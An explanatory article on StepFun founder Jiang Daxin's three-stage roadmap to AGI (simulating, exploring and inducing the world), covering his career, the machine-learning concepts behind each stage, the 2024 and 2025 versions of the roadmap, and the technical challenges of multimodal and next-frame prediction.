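# Jiang Daxin's three-stage roadmap to AGI: simulating, exploring and inducing the world

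## Jiang Daxin, StepFun and what the three stages mean

Jiang Daxin (姜大昕) is a computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of StepFun (阶跃星辰), a Shanghai company that trains large AI models. He expects AI to develop towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, in three stages: simulating the world (模拟世界), exploring the world (探索世界) and inducing the world (归纳世界). In the first stage, a model learns from data to reproduce the world as it appears in text, images and sound. In the second, a system acts and learns from the results. In the third, a system finds general laws in particular cases.

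### From Microsoft to StepFun

Jiang came to large models from research on language and search. He finished a doctorate in computer science at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2005, taught briefly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2007. The biography in Coursalytics' *Daxin Jiang* lists him as chief scientist of a Microsoft engineering center for Asia, where he led about 200 scientists and engineers. They built language technology for the search engine Bing, Microsoft 365 and the company's cloud services. According to Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026), he also became a corporate vice president, and the engineering association IEEE made him a fellow in 2024.

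During those years, Jiang co-wrote a post for Microsoft's *News & features* on how AI from Bing powers a service that lets developers search their own collections of documents. Nan Duan, one of his co-authors, later worked at StepFun and at first ran its video-generation model. Huxiu's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a long history of the company, credits Jiang with nearly 200 papers in natural language processing. The bibliographic listing *Daxin Jiang* lists at least 188 papers between 2003 and 2024, so the total is about right, but his fields also include data mining and bioinformatics.

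In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jiang gave Microsoft a ten-page technical document arguing that the company should train its own large model. Microsoft rejected the idea and kept backing OpenAI, and Jiang left to train one himself. This account comes second-hand from Huxiu, which relays it as a story the Chinese press had often repeated.

Jiang founded StepFun in April 2023. The name refers to the step function, an early activation function in neural networks (the rule that decides whether an artificial neuron fires), and the Chinese word also suggests a sudden leap. Several of the first senior people came from outside language research, including Zhang Xiangyu, who had co-written the paper on ResNet, a widely used design for image-recognition networks. Cheng, in *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise*, reports the team's view that AGI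 requires models that can see, hear and understand the physical world as well as think. This helps explain why all three of Jiang's stages are about "the world" rather than language or knowledge. The stages are easy to confuse with StepFun's technical route, a planned order of models that ends in world models. Jiang still ran research and daily operations after the company took on a new chairman in January 2026.

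### "Summarizing" and induction

Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* provides a detailed English record of the stages. It is the transcript of a panel at Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2024, in which Jiang names the stages as "simulating the world, exploring the world, and summarizing the world." Summarizing seems an odd final stage on the way to AGI, since language models could already summarize a long report in 2023.

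The translation problem comes from the word 归纳. In everyday Chinese it can mean "to sum up", so the translator had some grounds for the choice, but it is also the ordinary term for induction, the step from particular cases to a general rule. A summary of a hundred observations covers only those hundred, whereas an induction from them is also a claim about all later observations, so it can turn out to be false.

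Jay (2026), in *清华姚期智团队新作*, an article about a research project at Tsinghua University, uses a well-known example from the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with extraordinary precision, and Johannes Kepler found three laws of planetary motion in those records. Someone could have summarized Tycho's notebooks well without finding any of the laws.

Jiang's remarks on the panel support this reading. He called slow, deliberate reasoning "a foundational requirement for summarizing and understanding the world," where "summarizing" is unlikely to mean shortening a text.

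### The technical vocabulary

Jiang explains the stages with terms from machine learning, and most of them describe how a model learns.

Language models of the GPT type learn by next-token prediction. A token is a small unit of data, in text usually a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimizes

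−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions in the training text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Tokens can also stand for pieces of an image or a video. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Most of these models process each kind along a separate pathway, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. That piece also describes a 2026 paper in *Nature* by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that used next-token prediction for text, images and video. Jiang has a related aim, a single model that both interprets and produces images or video, which he calls unified understanding and generation. A GPT model that can answer a question about a paragraph can also write one. In 2024 Jiang pointed out that GPT models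 therefore already did both for text, but nobody had managed it for video.

Next-token prediction on human text is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. A driving model can learn the same way, by copying the steering and braking in recordings of human drivers. Imitation works well where good examples are plentiful, but the training objective treats any departure from the human example as an error, even if it is a better solution.

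Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of examples. The system tries something, receives a reward based on the outcome, and shifts towards behavior that earns more. It can therefore find solutions that no human example contained. Jiang's example on the panel was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. A game has a clear winner, and a program can play against itself as many times as its owners' budget allows. Most real-world tasks lack these advantages. Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-model company Shengshu AI, said on the same panel that rewards are straightforward for proving theorems or writing code, but that "good" and "bad" become ambiguous in autonomous driving or creative work.

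GMT8 Press' *Jiang Daxin, a stepping star, said* (2025) reports that Jiang argues human data is limited and biased, and that a system relying on it alone cannot surpass human intelligence. He expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to learn in future from their interactions with the environment. He was talking about agents, but it seems safe to infer that the same argument lies behind the exploring stage.

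Jiang borrows two terms from psychology that Daniel Kahneman made famous, System 1 for fast, instinctive thinking and System 2 for slow, deliberate thinking. He argues that next-token prediction confines a language model to System 1. In his account, GPT-4 could break a problem into steps but followed them in a single sequence, while System 2 requires trying several paths, noticing mistakes and going back. He credits reinforcement learning with making this possible in OpenAI's September 2024 model o1. The analogy is loose, because a model like o1 still produces its reasoning one token at a time, and the change is in the training that shapes which tokens it produces.

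"World model" is the least settled of these terms. Here it means a model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Given the present state s and an action a, it estimates the probability of each possible next state, p(s′ | s, a). The action matters because a model that can continue a video of traffic can't necessarily predict what would happen if one of the cars braked.

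Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer-vision researcher, has complained that "world model" is the most overused term in AI. TMTPost's *李飞飞万字长文刷屏* summarizes her proposal to divide world models by what they output. A renderer produces pixels for people to look at, a simulator produces the underlying state of a scene, with sound geometry and physics, and a planner produces actions. Many video generators are renderers. In an example of what can go wrong from Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, a dog runs behind a love seat and its collar disappears, and when the camera pans back the love seat has become a sofa. Each frame plausibly follows the last, but the system keeps no steady record of what is in the room.

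Jiang uses the term "world model" broadly. On the 2024 panel, he hoped for a "truly multi-modal world model" that could make long videos and serve as the brain of a robot. In Li's terms, that would be both a renderer and a planner, and it would be useful for both the simulating and exploring stages.

### One falling ball, three stages

A dropped ball makes the differences easier to see. The example is an illustration and does not come from Jiang.

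Suppose a video model has learned from many clips of falling balls, at ten frames a second. In successive tenths of a second, a ball drops 4.9 cm, then 14.7 cm, then 24.5 cm. If training has gone well, the model draws the ball about 34.3 cm further down in the next frame. It is simulating the fall, using what it learned from the clips about how the distance grows from frame to frame, without having been given a formula. But if every clip ended within a second, the training data doesn't cover a two-second fall, and the model may well draw a ball that looks right but is in the wrong place.

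An example of exploring is a robot arm that drops objects from a box. It predicts how long each one will take to land, then compares the prediction with the result. It can also choose what to drop next. A flat sheet of paper drifts down slowly, but the same sheet falls fast when crumpled into a ball. Its weight has not changed, so shape and air must matter. A library of clips might never contain that pair of drops, but the robot can create it on purpose.

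Inducing would be to arrive at the law

d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance fallen from rest, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. The law gives 4.9 m after one second and 19.6 m after two, whether or not the system has ever seen a fall that long. It carries over to other places too. With the Moon's weaker gravity, about 1.6 metres per second squared, the same formula gives roughly 0.8 m after one second. And it comes with a condition, that air resistance is small enough to ignore, which the robot's experiment with the paper had already brought to light.

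The data alone do not force this law on anyone. Take the start of the fall and the positions after 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The formula

d = 4.9t² + 10t(t − 0.1)(t − 0.2)(t − 0.3)

fits all four points exactly, because the added term is zero at each of them. After one second it gives 9.94 m, about twice the true distance. Any finite set of measurements allows endlessly many such rivals. A system that induces laws therefore needs some preference for simple ones, and it needs to go back and test: one longer drop disposes of this rival. So inducing depends on exploring even after the system has written a formula down.

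A language model can already recite d = ½gt², but this is imitation, because the formula is in many textbooks. To show induction, a system would have to find a law that its training data did not contain. Jay mentions an old thought experiment in which an AI learns only what people knew before Newton and then has to derive gravitation, but notes that in practice later knowledge easily leaks into the training data.

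The Tsinghua project gets around this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on them and, as it played, wrote itself dense, accurate notes on their mechanics, which Jay compares to Tycho's notebook. The researchers then altered a level that takes at least 19 moves so that it allowed only 18. After eight tries the model correctly concluded that 18 was too few, but it put the minimum at 22. In 12 such tests, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together recognized only five times that the task was impossible, and in four of those five they gave a wrong minimum. The Tsinghua system explores a game, condenses what it sees into general rules and states them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. On the 18-move level, it needed two attempts to prove that no solution exists and to show that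 one more move would be enough. Twelve tests are a small sample, but they distinguish keeping a good record from understanding the rule, which the 99.9% score did not.

### What kind of roadmap it is

Jiang's roadmap is a few sentences that he repeats in talks and briefings, changing the examples as new models come out. He has not set it out in a paper or published tests for when a stage is complete. For example, he has not specified how faithful a simulation must be before the world counts as simulated, or whether one new law of nature would be enough for inducing or the system would have to find laws across many sciences. Any claim that AI has "reached" one of his stages therefore depends on the judgment of the person making it.

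Like many executives' roadmaps, Jiang's includes no tests for its stages. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, proposed three stages toward superintelligence. As Huanqiu reported them, AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu defines his stages by AI's relation to people and Jiang by its relation to the world, so the two schemes can classify the same system differently. An AI that writes software unaided is clearly in Wu's second stage, but its stage in Jiang's scheme depends on whether a computer's file system counts as "the world." *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) is about testing for such stages.

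Jiang's stages can overlap, although the word implies that one has to end before the next begins. On the panel in September 2024, he said that the previous few months had brought significant breakthroughs in all three.

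## The 2024 version: GPT-4o, Tesla's driving software and o1 as examples

In July 2024 StepFun launched three models at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Step-2 was a language model with a trillion parameters, Step-1.5V a multimodal model and Step-1X an image generator. Step-2 is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network is divided into specialist parts and only a few of them run for each token, so it takes less computation to run than its size suggests. Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series* reports that Step-2 came close to GPT-4 in mathematics, logic and programming, a claim that apparently came from the company.

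At the launch, Jiang called a trillion parameters the basic threshold for AGI, and multimodal models the only way to get there. At a side event on July 6, he predicted that language models would eventually have hundreds of trillions of parameters, according to *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says start-up founder* (Chen, 2024). He based this on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve, with diminishing returns, as their parameters, data and computing power grow. As evidence for these laws, he cited the progress of OpenAI's GPT models and the money that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were putting into supercomputing centers. The spending is weak evidence, since it only shows that those companies believed in scaling. He also said that shortages of data and people, and doubts about the return on investment, might slow progress.

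The prediction was bold for a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training data. A model with 100 trillion parameters would be a hundred times the size of Step-2, so if its training data grew in proportion, training it would take about ten thousand times as much computing.

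Jiang's other claim, about multimodality, was common that week. China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) quotes experts at the conference saying much the same. Jiang's reason, according to Tech Edition's *The founder says Chinese AI can thrive with bigger models and more*, was that a model working with images and other data can form an internal representation of the outside world. He wanted a single model that could both understand and generate, which StepFun didn't have yet. In a talk for programmers, *如何引入多模态大模型，丰富你的产品体验* (2025), StepFun product manager Bai Huancheng listed Step-1.5V for understanding video and Step-1X for generating images.

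All this is close to what Jiang means by simulating the world, but the three stages don't appear in any of these WAIC reports. The earliest known statement of them is from two months later, on the panel at Alibaba's Apsara conference. He introduced them with "We have always believed", so he had probably used them before, perhaps only inside the company.

### GPT-4o and simulating

The panel's moderator, Zhang Peng, opened by asking whether progress towards AGI had sped up or slowed down over the previous 18 months. Jiang said it had sped up and cited three releases: OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, version 12 of Tesla's driving software, and OpenAI's o1 the week before the panel. According to the transcript from Geopolitechs, he then matched them, in that order, to simulating, exploring and inducing.

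GPT-4o takes in text, sound and images. Before it, a spoken conversation with ChatGPT ran through three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The transcript left out tone of voice and background noise, so the language model couldn't use them. GPT-4o processes the sound directly. Jiang valued it for combining what separate models had done. He argued that the physical world comes to us as sights, sounds and words together, so a model that combines them can simulate it better.

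Jiang chose GPT-4o as his example for this stage, even though OpenAI had presented Sora, its video generator, that February as a step towards simulating the physical world. He mentioned Sora only as one of the separate models that came before GPT-4o. For him, then, handling many kinds of data in one model mattered more for simulating than producing realistic video did.

His description of GPT-4o was too generous, though. He said it had brought the earlier models together "in a unified framework", and his list of them included Sora and the image generator DALL·E. Later on the same panel he conceded that GPT-4o could not generate video. It was not yet making images for the public either: OpenAI released that ability only on March 25, 2025. In OpenAI's *推出 4o 图像生成* (2025), the company explains that it trained the model on the joint distribution of online images and text. This is close to a mathematical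 statement of what Jiang wanted. A model that describes pictures estimates p(text | image), and a model that draws from a description estimates p(image | text). The joint distribution contains both, because

p(text | image) = p(text, image) / p(image)

and

p(image | text) = p(text, image) / p(text).

So a model that had learned the joint distribution perfectly could describe and draw equally well. Real models only approximate it, and video is harder than still images because the model also has to get changes over time right.

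### Tesla's FSD V12 and exploring

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver supervises. Before version 12, it relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Across the industry, even several hundred thousand lines of such code could not cover every situation on the road, according to 崔 (2024) in *AI让“想象力”变成“生产力*, a report from the Apsara conference. Version 12 replaced the rules with an end-to-end neural network that takes in camera images and outputs control commands.

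KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, recounts an example used to argue for this design. A large puddle lies ahead, and the only way around it is through the oncoming lane. A traditional rule would forbid entering that lane, but the road is empty and the view is clear, so the network drives around the puddle, as most people would.

Jiang chose FSD V12 because it turns sensor input directly into actions, linking the digital world to the physical one. He thought it suggested a way for other smart devices to use large models to explore their surroundings.

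Whether FSD V12 explores in the sense of Jiang's second stage depends on how it learned. 崔 writes that end-to-end driving models learn directly from huge amounts of visual data on human driving. This is imitation, though Tesla has not published a full account of how it trained version 12 and may have used some reinforcement learning as well. Other accounts are also consistent with imitation. TMTPost's *2025T-EDGE 全球对话丨主题日*, for instance, says that the system improves as Tesla's cars cover more miles and collect more data. The puddle example is consistent with imitation too, because a network could learn to drive around a puddle by copying people who did, without trying the alternatives.

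Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of a car that has drifted half out of its lane, so a system trained only to imitate them gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A system that learns by trial and error makes those mistakes, usually in a simulator, and learns how to recover from them.

By the standard of Jiang's 2025 remarks on the limits of human data, which GMT8 Press reported, FSD V12 acts in the world but does little exploring. The fleet as a whole arguably explores even if no single car does, because Tesla collects difficult cases from the cars and trains the next version on them. But engineers decide what goes into the training data, and that version may still be learning to copy human drivers.

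### o1 and inducing

Jiang had most to say about o1, and gave two reasons for thinking it important.

The first was that o1 could do System 2 thinking, which he said no language model had shown before. He said o1 could try several paths and correct itself, while GPT-4 followed a single sequence of steps. OpenAI had added reinforcement learning to imitation learning, so in his view o1 had both System 1 and System 2.

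The OpenAI researcher Mark Chen used the same vocabulary in a talk. A listener's notes, *Mark Chen 演講筆記 teaching GPTs to reason* (2024), record him as saying that language models were fine at System 1 and bad at System 2. The notes also show that Jiang's contrast is a bit too sharp, because before o1 researchers already got several paths out of a language model by asking it to think step by step, running it many times and taking the most common answer.

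Majority voting can make a model less accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over five independent attempts raises this to about 68%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers its accuracy to about 32%. Because the attempts are independent, voting only strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. A model like o1 can detect a failed step during an attempt and go back. Broadly, it learns to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

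Jiang's second reason was that o1 made reinforcement learning more general. DeepMind had used it in AlphaGo, but only to play Go. Jiang named AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as another narrow success of the method. That was a mistake, since AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out, but it doesn't undermine his comparison with AlphaGo. OpenAI had applied one training approach to many kinds of problems. Jiang called o1 "just the beginning" and thought the open question was how far the approach would scale.

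Zhu Jun of Shengshu AI was more cautious about how general the method was. He said that checking a final answer is fairly easy, but judging every step of the reasoning is much harder because experts have to label the steps. Jiang's optimism has held up better. In *林俊旸离职后首发长文* (2026), written after he left Alibaba's Qwen team, Lin Junyang credits o1 with showing that developers could train a model to think, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 with proving that others could reproduce and scale the method.

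o1 also affected what Jiang said about size. In July he had predicted models of hundreds of trillions of parameters. In September he acknowledged a common belief that growth beyond GPT-4's size, which he put at about a trillion, brought diminishing returns, and he was unsure whether reinforcement learning would change that. If a larger model found better lines of reasoning in training, the extra cost might pay off after all. He was certain only that reinforcement learning would need more computing, both to train models and to run them. As evidence he said that OpenAI had used tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips for several months on what the English transcript calls its "strawberry-picking model". This is almost certainly a garbled reference to Strawberry, OpenAI's code name for o1, and Jiang gave no source for the figure.

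None of this explains why slow reasoning belongs under inducing. Inducing means finding a law, but most of the mathematics and programming problems that made o1 famous supply the rules and require the solver to work out a consequence, as when a student uses the law of falling bodies to calculate how long a ball takes to drop 19.6 metres. The two tasks do share some skills, since anyone looking for a law has to propose candidates, work out what each would predict and reject the ones that fail. This is probably why Jiang called System 2 "a foundational requirement" for the third stage, a weaker claim than saying that o1 had begun to induce. Yet a moment later he said that o1 represented an advance in that stage.

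The weaker claim has better support. Jay's article on the Tsinghua project describes something close to a controlled comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that usually went wrong on the impossible levels, but the Tsinghua system got the 18-move level right using the same model. The difference was that the system has the model write its guesses about a game as Python code and correct them against new observations before it tries to prove anything. With the related model Opus 5, the system completed all 183 levels of ARC-AGI-3, using 43% as many actions as the human baseline. So an excellent slow reasoner did not reliably find the rules when left to itself, but did much better when made to test its guesses. However, these games are small worlds with exact rules, which makes them simpler than nature.

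### The order of the stages

The systems that Jiang chose did not arrive in the order of his stages or build on one another, which they should have done if the stages were strictly successive. Tesla began moving FSD, his example of exploring, to a single network at the end of 2023, according to *世界模型，大语言模型之后的第二场革命*, an essay on world models. That was months before GPT-4o, his example of simulating. The preview version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, his example of the last stage, worked only with text and could neither see nor act.

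The examples also fit each other's stages surprisingly well. o1 learned by trial and reward, as an explorer does, though on written problems. FSD V12 learned largely by reproducing examples, which is closer to simulating. Jiang seems to have sorted the three more by what they dealt with (the look and sound of the world, action in it, thought about it) than by how they learned, although in 2025 he did link reinforcement learning to exploring.

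Zhu Jun offered a different order on the same panel. His scale, which matches one that OpenAI was reported to be using that summer, has five levels:

- L1: chatbots, such as ChatGPT
- L2: reasoners, which solve complex problems
- L3: agents, which interact with the physical world and change it
- L4: innovators, which discover and create new knowledge
- L5: organizers, which coordinate whole systems efficiently

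Zhu ranks systems by what they can do, and on his scale a system may reach a level in some narrow tasks long before it does so in general. He said that o1 had reached L2 in certain tasks and that AI as a whole was early in L2. Jiang's third stage looks most like L4, the level at which systems make discoveries. Jiang used o1 to illustrate that stage, but Zhu's scale places it two levels lower.

Zhu and Jiang also disagree about whether reasoning or acting comes first. Zhu's order, with reasoning first, makes sense for building useful machines, because an agent that can't plan won't get far with a complicated task. Jiang's makes sense for science, where people usually have to observe and experiment before they can find a law. But when Jiang talked about products, he put reasoning before action, as Zhu did. In February 2025 he told 新民晚报 (2025), a Shanghai newspaper, that AI agents needed multimodal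 ability and slow thinking before they could take off, and that there had been breakthroughs in both in 2024.

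## The 2025 version: from multimodal models to reinforcement learning to scientific discovery

Jiang made that remark about agents at StepFun's first open day for developers, held in Shanghai on February 21, 2025. He said that an agent needs multimodality to perceive its surroundings and slow thinking to plan, try things out and correct its mistakes. *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元* (Qingshan, 2025) describes two demonstrations. One agent talked with its user and gave reminders suited to the user's surroundings. Another, nicknamed "Little God of Wealth" (小财神), read financial news, worked out which sectors and stocks it affected and wrote a report.

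Jiang told 新民晚报 that agents on phones, cars and other devices would have five levels: simple tasks, combined tasks, complex tasks, tasks the agent starts on its own, and emotional companionship. This list doesn't include scientific discovery and reads as a plan for products. But at the same event he also described StepFun's models as ranging from language to multimodality and from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. He mentioned both progressions again in May, when he returned to the roadmap.

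### Five technical steps beside three stages

At a press briefing in Beijing on May 8, 2025, Jiang said that the whole industry had broadly followed his three stages. He also described a technical sequence alongside them: single-modality models, multimodal models, unified understanding and generation, reinforcement learning, and finally AI for Science, the use of AI to make scientific discoveries.

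The five steps line up most naturally with the three stages as follows. This pairing is an inference from the order of the two lists and the meaning of the stages.

| Stage | Jiang's example in 2024 | Technical steps in 2025 (inferred pairing) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the world | GPT-4o | Single modality, multimodality, unified understanding and generation |
| Exploring the world | Tesla's FSD V12 | Reinforcement learning |
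| Inducing the world | o1 | AI for Science |

If this is right, reasoning by reinforcement learning moved from the third stage to the second in the 2025 sequence, which ends with scientific discovery. The change is an improvement because scientific discovery is a much better example of finding laws than o1 was, and because learning by trial and reward fits best under exploring.

AI for Science fairly clearly matches inducing. The match between reinforcement learning and exploring is less certain, because a method can serve more than one stage and a laboratory could use reinforcement learning to look for new laws. *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (Zhang, 2025), published the day after the briefing, reports that Jiang named three directions for StepFun: reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, unified understanding and generation for images and video, and agents that extend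 into the physical world through self-driving cars and humanoid robots. That list separates reasoning from acting in the world, whereas the table puts both under exploring, which is another reason for caution. Perhaps Jiang thinks of a reasoning model as exploring possible solutions, but that is very different from a robot exploring a kitchen.

Jiang's claim that the industry has broadly followed this sequence is only loosely true. The sequence works better as a list of what he thinks AGI needs than as a history. By May 2025 reinforcement learning was already working well in o1 and DeepSeek's R1, although Jiang regarded the previous step, unified understanding and generation, as unsolved for images and video. StepFun had also gone out of order by releasing its first reasoning model, Step R-mini, that January. AlphaFold, which most people would count as AI for Science, was already highly accurate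 in 2020, before any of these models came out.

### Why a missing modality would delay AGI

Jiang said at the briefing that a gap in any part of multimodality would delay AGI. He reasons that human intelligence includes vision, spatial sense and movement as well as language, so a system that lacks any of them doesn't have the human breadth he means by AGI.

Part of this is true by definition. If AGI requires all four abilities, it arrives when the slowest of them does:

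T(AGI) = max(T(language), T(vision), T(space), T(movement)),

where each T is the time at which AI reaches the human level in that ability. But the formula does not support "any gap". Suppose vision would be ready in three years and movement in six. A two-year setback in vision would then change nothing, while a one-year setback in movement would put off AGI by a year.

For every gap to matter, the abilities must depend on one another. In Jiang's view of agents, they do to some extent, since an agent can't plan well in surroundings it perceives badly. But a text model that is good at programming can also help engineers build vision models faster.

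Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, later took much the same position as Jiang. A May 2026 NetEase article reports his view that long tasks depend on perceiving the environment and that agents need multimodality to be of real use. But the article also ranks Zhipu among the world's leading open-source developers after a push on programming and long-running agent tasks, while Tang was still promising a natively multimodal flagship model. Coding agents can evidently be quite capable with little visual input. This weakens the case that agents need multimodality to be useful, though it doesn't refute Jiang, whose claim is about AGI.

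The view also suits StepFun's business. Zhang reports that the company had released 22 models, had earned the nickname "Multimodal King" and believed its range of multimodal models set it apart from OpenAI and Google.

StepFun's technical route starts with the same three steps as the sequence from the briefing, then leads to a world model. Zhang reports that Jiang considers unified understanding and generation crucial to building one. A model that can interpret a scene and generate what follows has much of what a world model needs, though it would still have to predict the effects of actions.

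By then StepFun had a unified model for sound, Step-Audio, released in February 2025. In slides, the company's product manager Bai Huancheng describes it as combining generation and understanding. Combining the two was harder for images. Step1X-Edit, an image editor from April, uses a multimodal language model to interpret the picture and the user's request, and a separate network to draw the result.

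### The teacher and the painter

Jiang used the example of a teacher at a blackboard to explain why generating video requires understanding. A model that continues such a video could get the arm, the chalk and the light right and still write nonsense. If the board reads 3x + 5 = 20, the next line should be 3x = 15, and the model has to follow the algebra to write it reliably.

*What Happens Next?* (2025) sets a similar problem, next scene prediction, in which a model has to generate the scene that follows the ones it has seen. The new scene must look real, make causal sense, and keep the story and its emotions consistent. The researchers use a single model for both understanding and video synthesis, much as Jiang recommends.

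His other example was a painter who, partway through a picture, steps back, sees that an arm is too long and repaints it. This is slow thinking applied to images. A generator can do this only if it can evaluate its own picture.

Neither example quite proves that one model has to do both jobs. A language model could solve the equation and tell a video model what to write, and a separate critic could send the painter's picture back for changes. The better argument for a single model is that information is lost when one model passes it to another. A written criticism of a painting leaves out even more than the speech transcripts that GPT-4o did away with. A single model could also use what it learns from looking at arms when it draws one.

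### Predicting the next frame

The obvious counterpart of next-token prediction for video is next-frame prediction, which Jiang called an unsolved problem. To explain why it is harder, he compared a language model's vocabulary of a few hundred thousand tokens with an image of a million dimensions.

Jiang is right that images are much bigger, but the two numbers he compared can't be compared directly. Vocabulary size counts the options at one step, while dimensions count the variables in the whole image. A fairer comparison is between a whole image and a whole text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens, a number with about 5,300 digits. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with the usual 16.8 million colors for each pixel, the number of possible versions has about 7.2 million digits. A text would need about 1.4 million tokens, or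 roughly a million English words, to have as many.

The real difficulty is assigning probabilities. A language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The sum has one term for each token, and adding up 200,000 numbers is easy for a computer. For a whole frame x, with brightness and color treated as continuous, the corresponding formula is

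p(x) = exp(f(x)) / ∫ exp(f(y)) dy,

where f is the model's score for a frame and the integral runs over all possible frames. In a million dimensions, nobody can calculate that integral for a general f. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ frames to add up.

A tempting shortcut is to skip the probabilities and train the model to predict a single frame with the smallest average error. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to write a 3 or an 8. Some pixels will then be white (1) if she writes one digit and black (0) if she writes the other. If the model predicts the value a for such a pixel, its expected squared error is

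½(1 − a)² + ½a²,

which is smallest at a = ½. The model therefore paints the pixel gray, and the board shows a ghostly blend of 3 and 8 that no teacher would write. A language model in the same position gives each digit a probability of 50% and picks one.

Researchers have better ways around the problem, such as turning images into tokens. *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) converted images and videos into 420 billion tokens and trained a model to predict the next one, without any text. Performance improved as the model and the variety of data grew. GPT-style training on images was therefore possible before Jiang's briefing, but turning images into tokens can lose detail. If a tokenizer represents a frame with 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, it reduces a raw million-pixel image from 24 million bits to 13,312. Most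 of what it drops is redundant, but it may also drop a thin chalk stroke, which could turn an 8 on a blackboard into a 3.

Diffusion models, which many video generators use, start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each level of noise the model only has to learn in which direction a frame becomes more probable. In the formula above, that direction is the gradient of log p(x). The integral is the same for every x, so it drops out:

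∇ log p(x) = ∇ f(x).

This works very well for making pictures. But removing noise is a different task from answering questions about a picture, so a diffusion model that makes good pictures isn't necessarily good at interpreting them.

Another problem is that consecutive frames are nearly identical. In a twenty-fifth of a second, the chalk might change 500 pixels out of a million, so a model that copies the previous frame gets 99.95% of the pixels right without learning any algebra. *A Survey on Future Frame Synthesis* (2024) finds that methods which generate future frames from scratch work mainly on pixels and often miss the meaning of a scene. *InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model trained to reconstruct video pixel by pixel has trouble converging on a good solution.

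At the end of 2025, forward prediction was still not the standard way to train vision models. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most generative training for vision hid parts of the input and had the model fill them in, as Google's language model BERT does with words. This often neglects the order of events in a video. The few GPT-style methods had trouble locating meaning in the image and generated poor pictures. The paper presents a next-frame model meant to fix these faults, so Jiang's "unsolved" was still a fair description some months after he said it.

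Jiang estimated that multimodal work stood where language models had been before GPT-1. GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, showed that a model trained to predict the next token in ordinary text could handle many different language tasks after a little extra training. He presumably meant that vision had no comparable training method yet.

OpenAI put video further ahead than Jiang did. In *Sora 2 发布* (2025), published that September, OpenAI called the first Sora, from February 2024, the "GPT-1 moment" for video and Sora 2 its "GPT-3.5 moment". In earlier models' videos, the ball might jump into the hoop even when a basketball player missed the shot, whereas in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard. OpenAI had a product to sell, and it was judging how well a model generates. Jiang wanted one training task to produce both generation and understanding, which a realistic rebound doesn't demonstrate.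 But OpenAI also wrote that large-scale training on video was in its infancy compared with language, so the two views are closer than the labels suggest.

Jiang's estimate fits less well with his February remark that multimodality had made a breakthrough in 2024. The two are consistent if agents only need to perceive the world well, while AGI also needs to generate it. In that case, generation is the unsolved part of multimodality, and it isn't what holds agents back.

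### From useful models to agents that learn for themselves

In July 2025 Jiang talked more about cost and customers than about AGI. StepFun announced Step 3, a multimodal reasoning model, on July 25, the day before that year's WAIC. Li Wenyao (2025) reports in *阶跃星辰发布新一代基模Step 3 将面向全球开源* that Jiang said reinforcement learning had clearly improved model performance, but he doubted that better performance was the same as greater value. He said StepFun had gone back to what customers needed.

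StepFun designed Step 3 to balance intelligence with efficiency, and formed an alliance with Chinese chip and platform companies so that the model would run on their hardware. Huawei's Ascend chips could run it at launch. Step 3 has 321 billion parameters, of which 38 billion are active for each token. A year earlier, Jiang had called a trillion parameters the basic threshold for AGI, and StepFun's new main model was only about a third of that size. He may not have changed his mind, since Step 3 was for immediate use and income from a cheap model can fund a larger one later. He had told Zhang in May that applications also supply data for improving the models.

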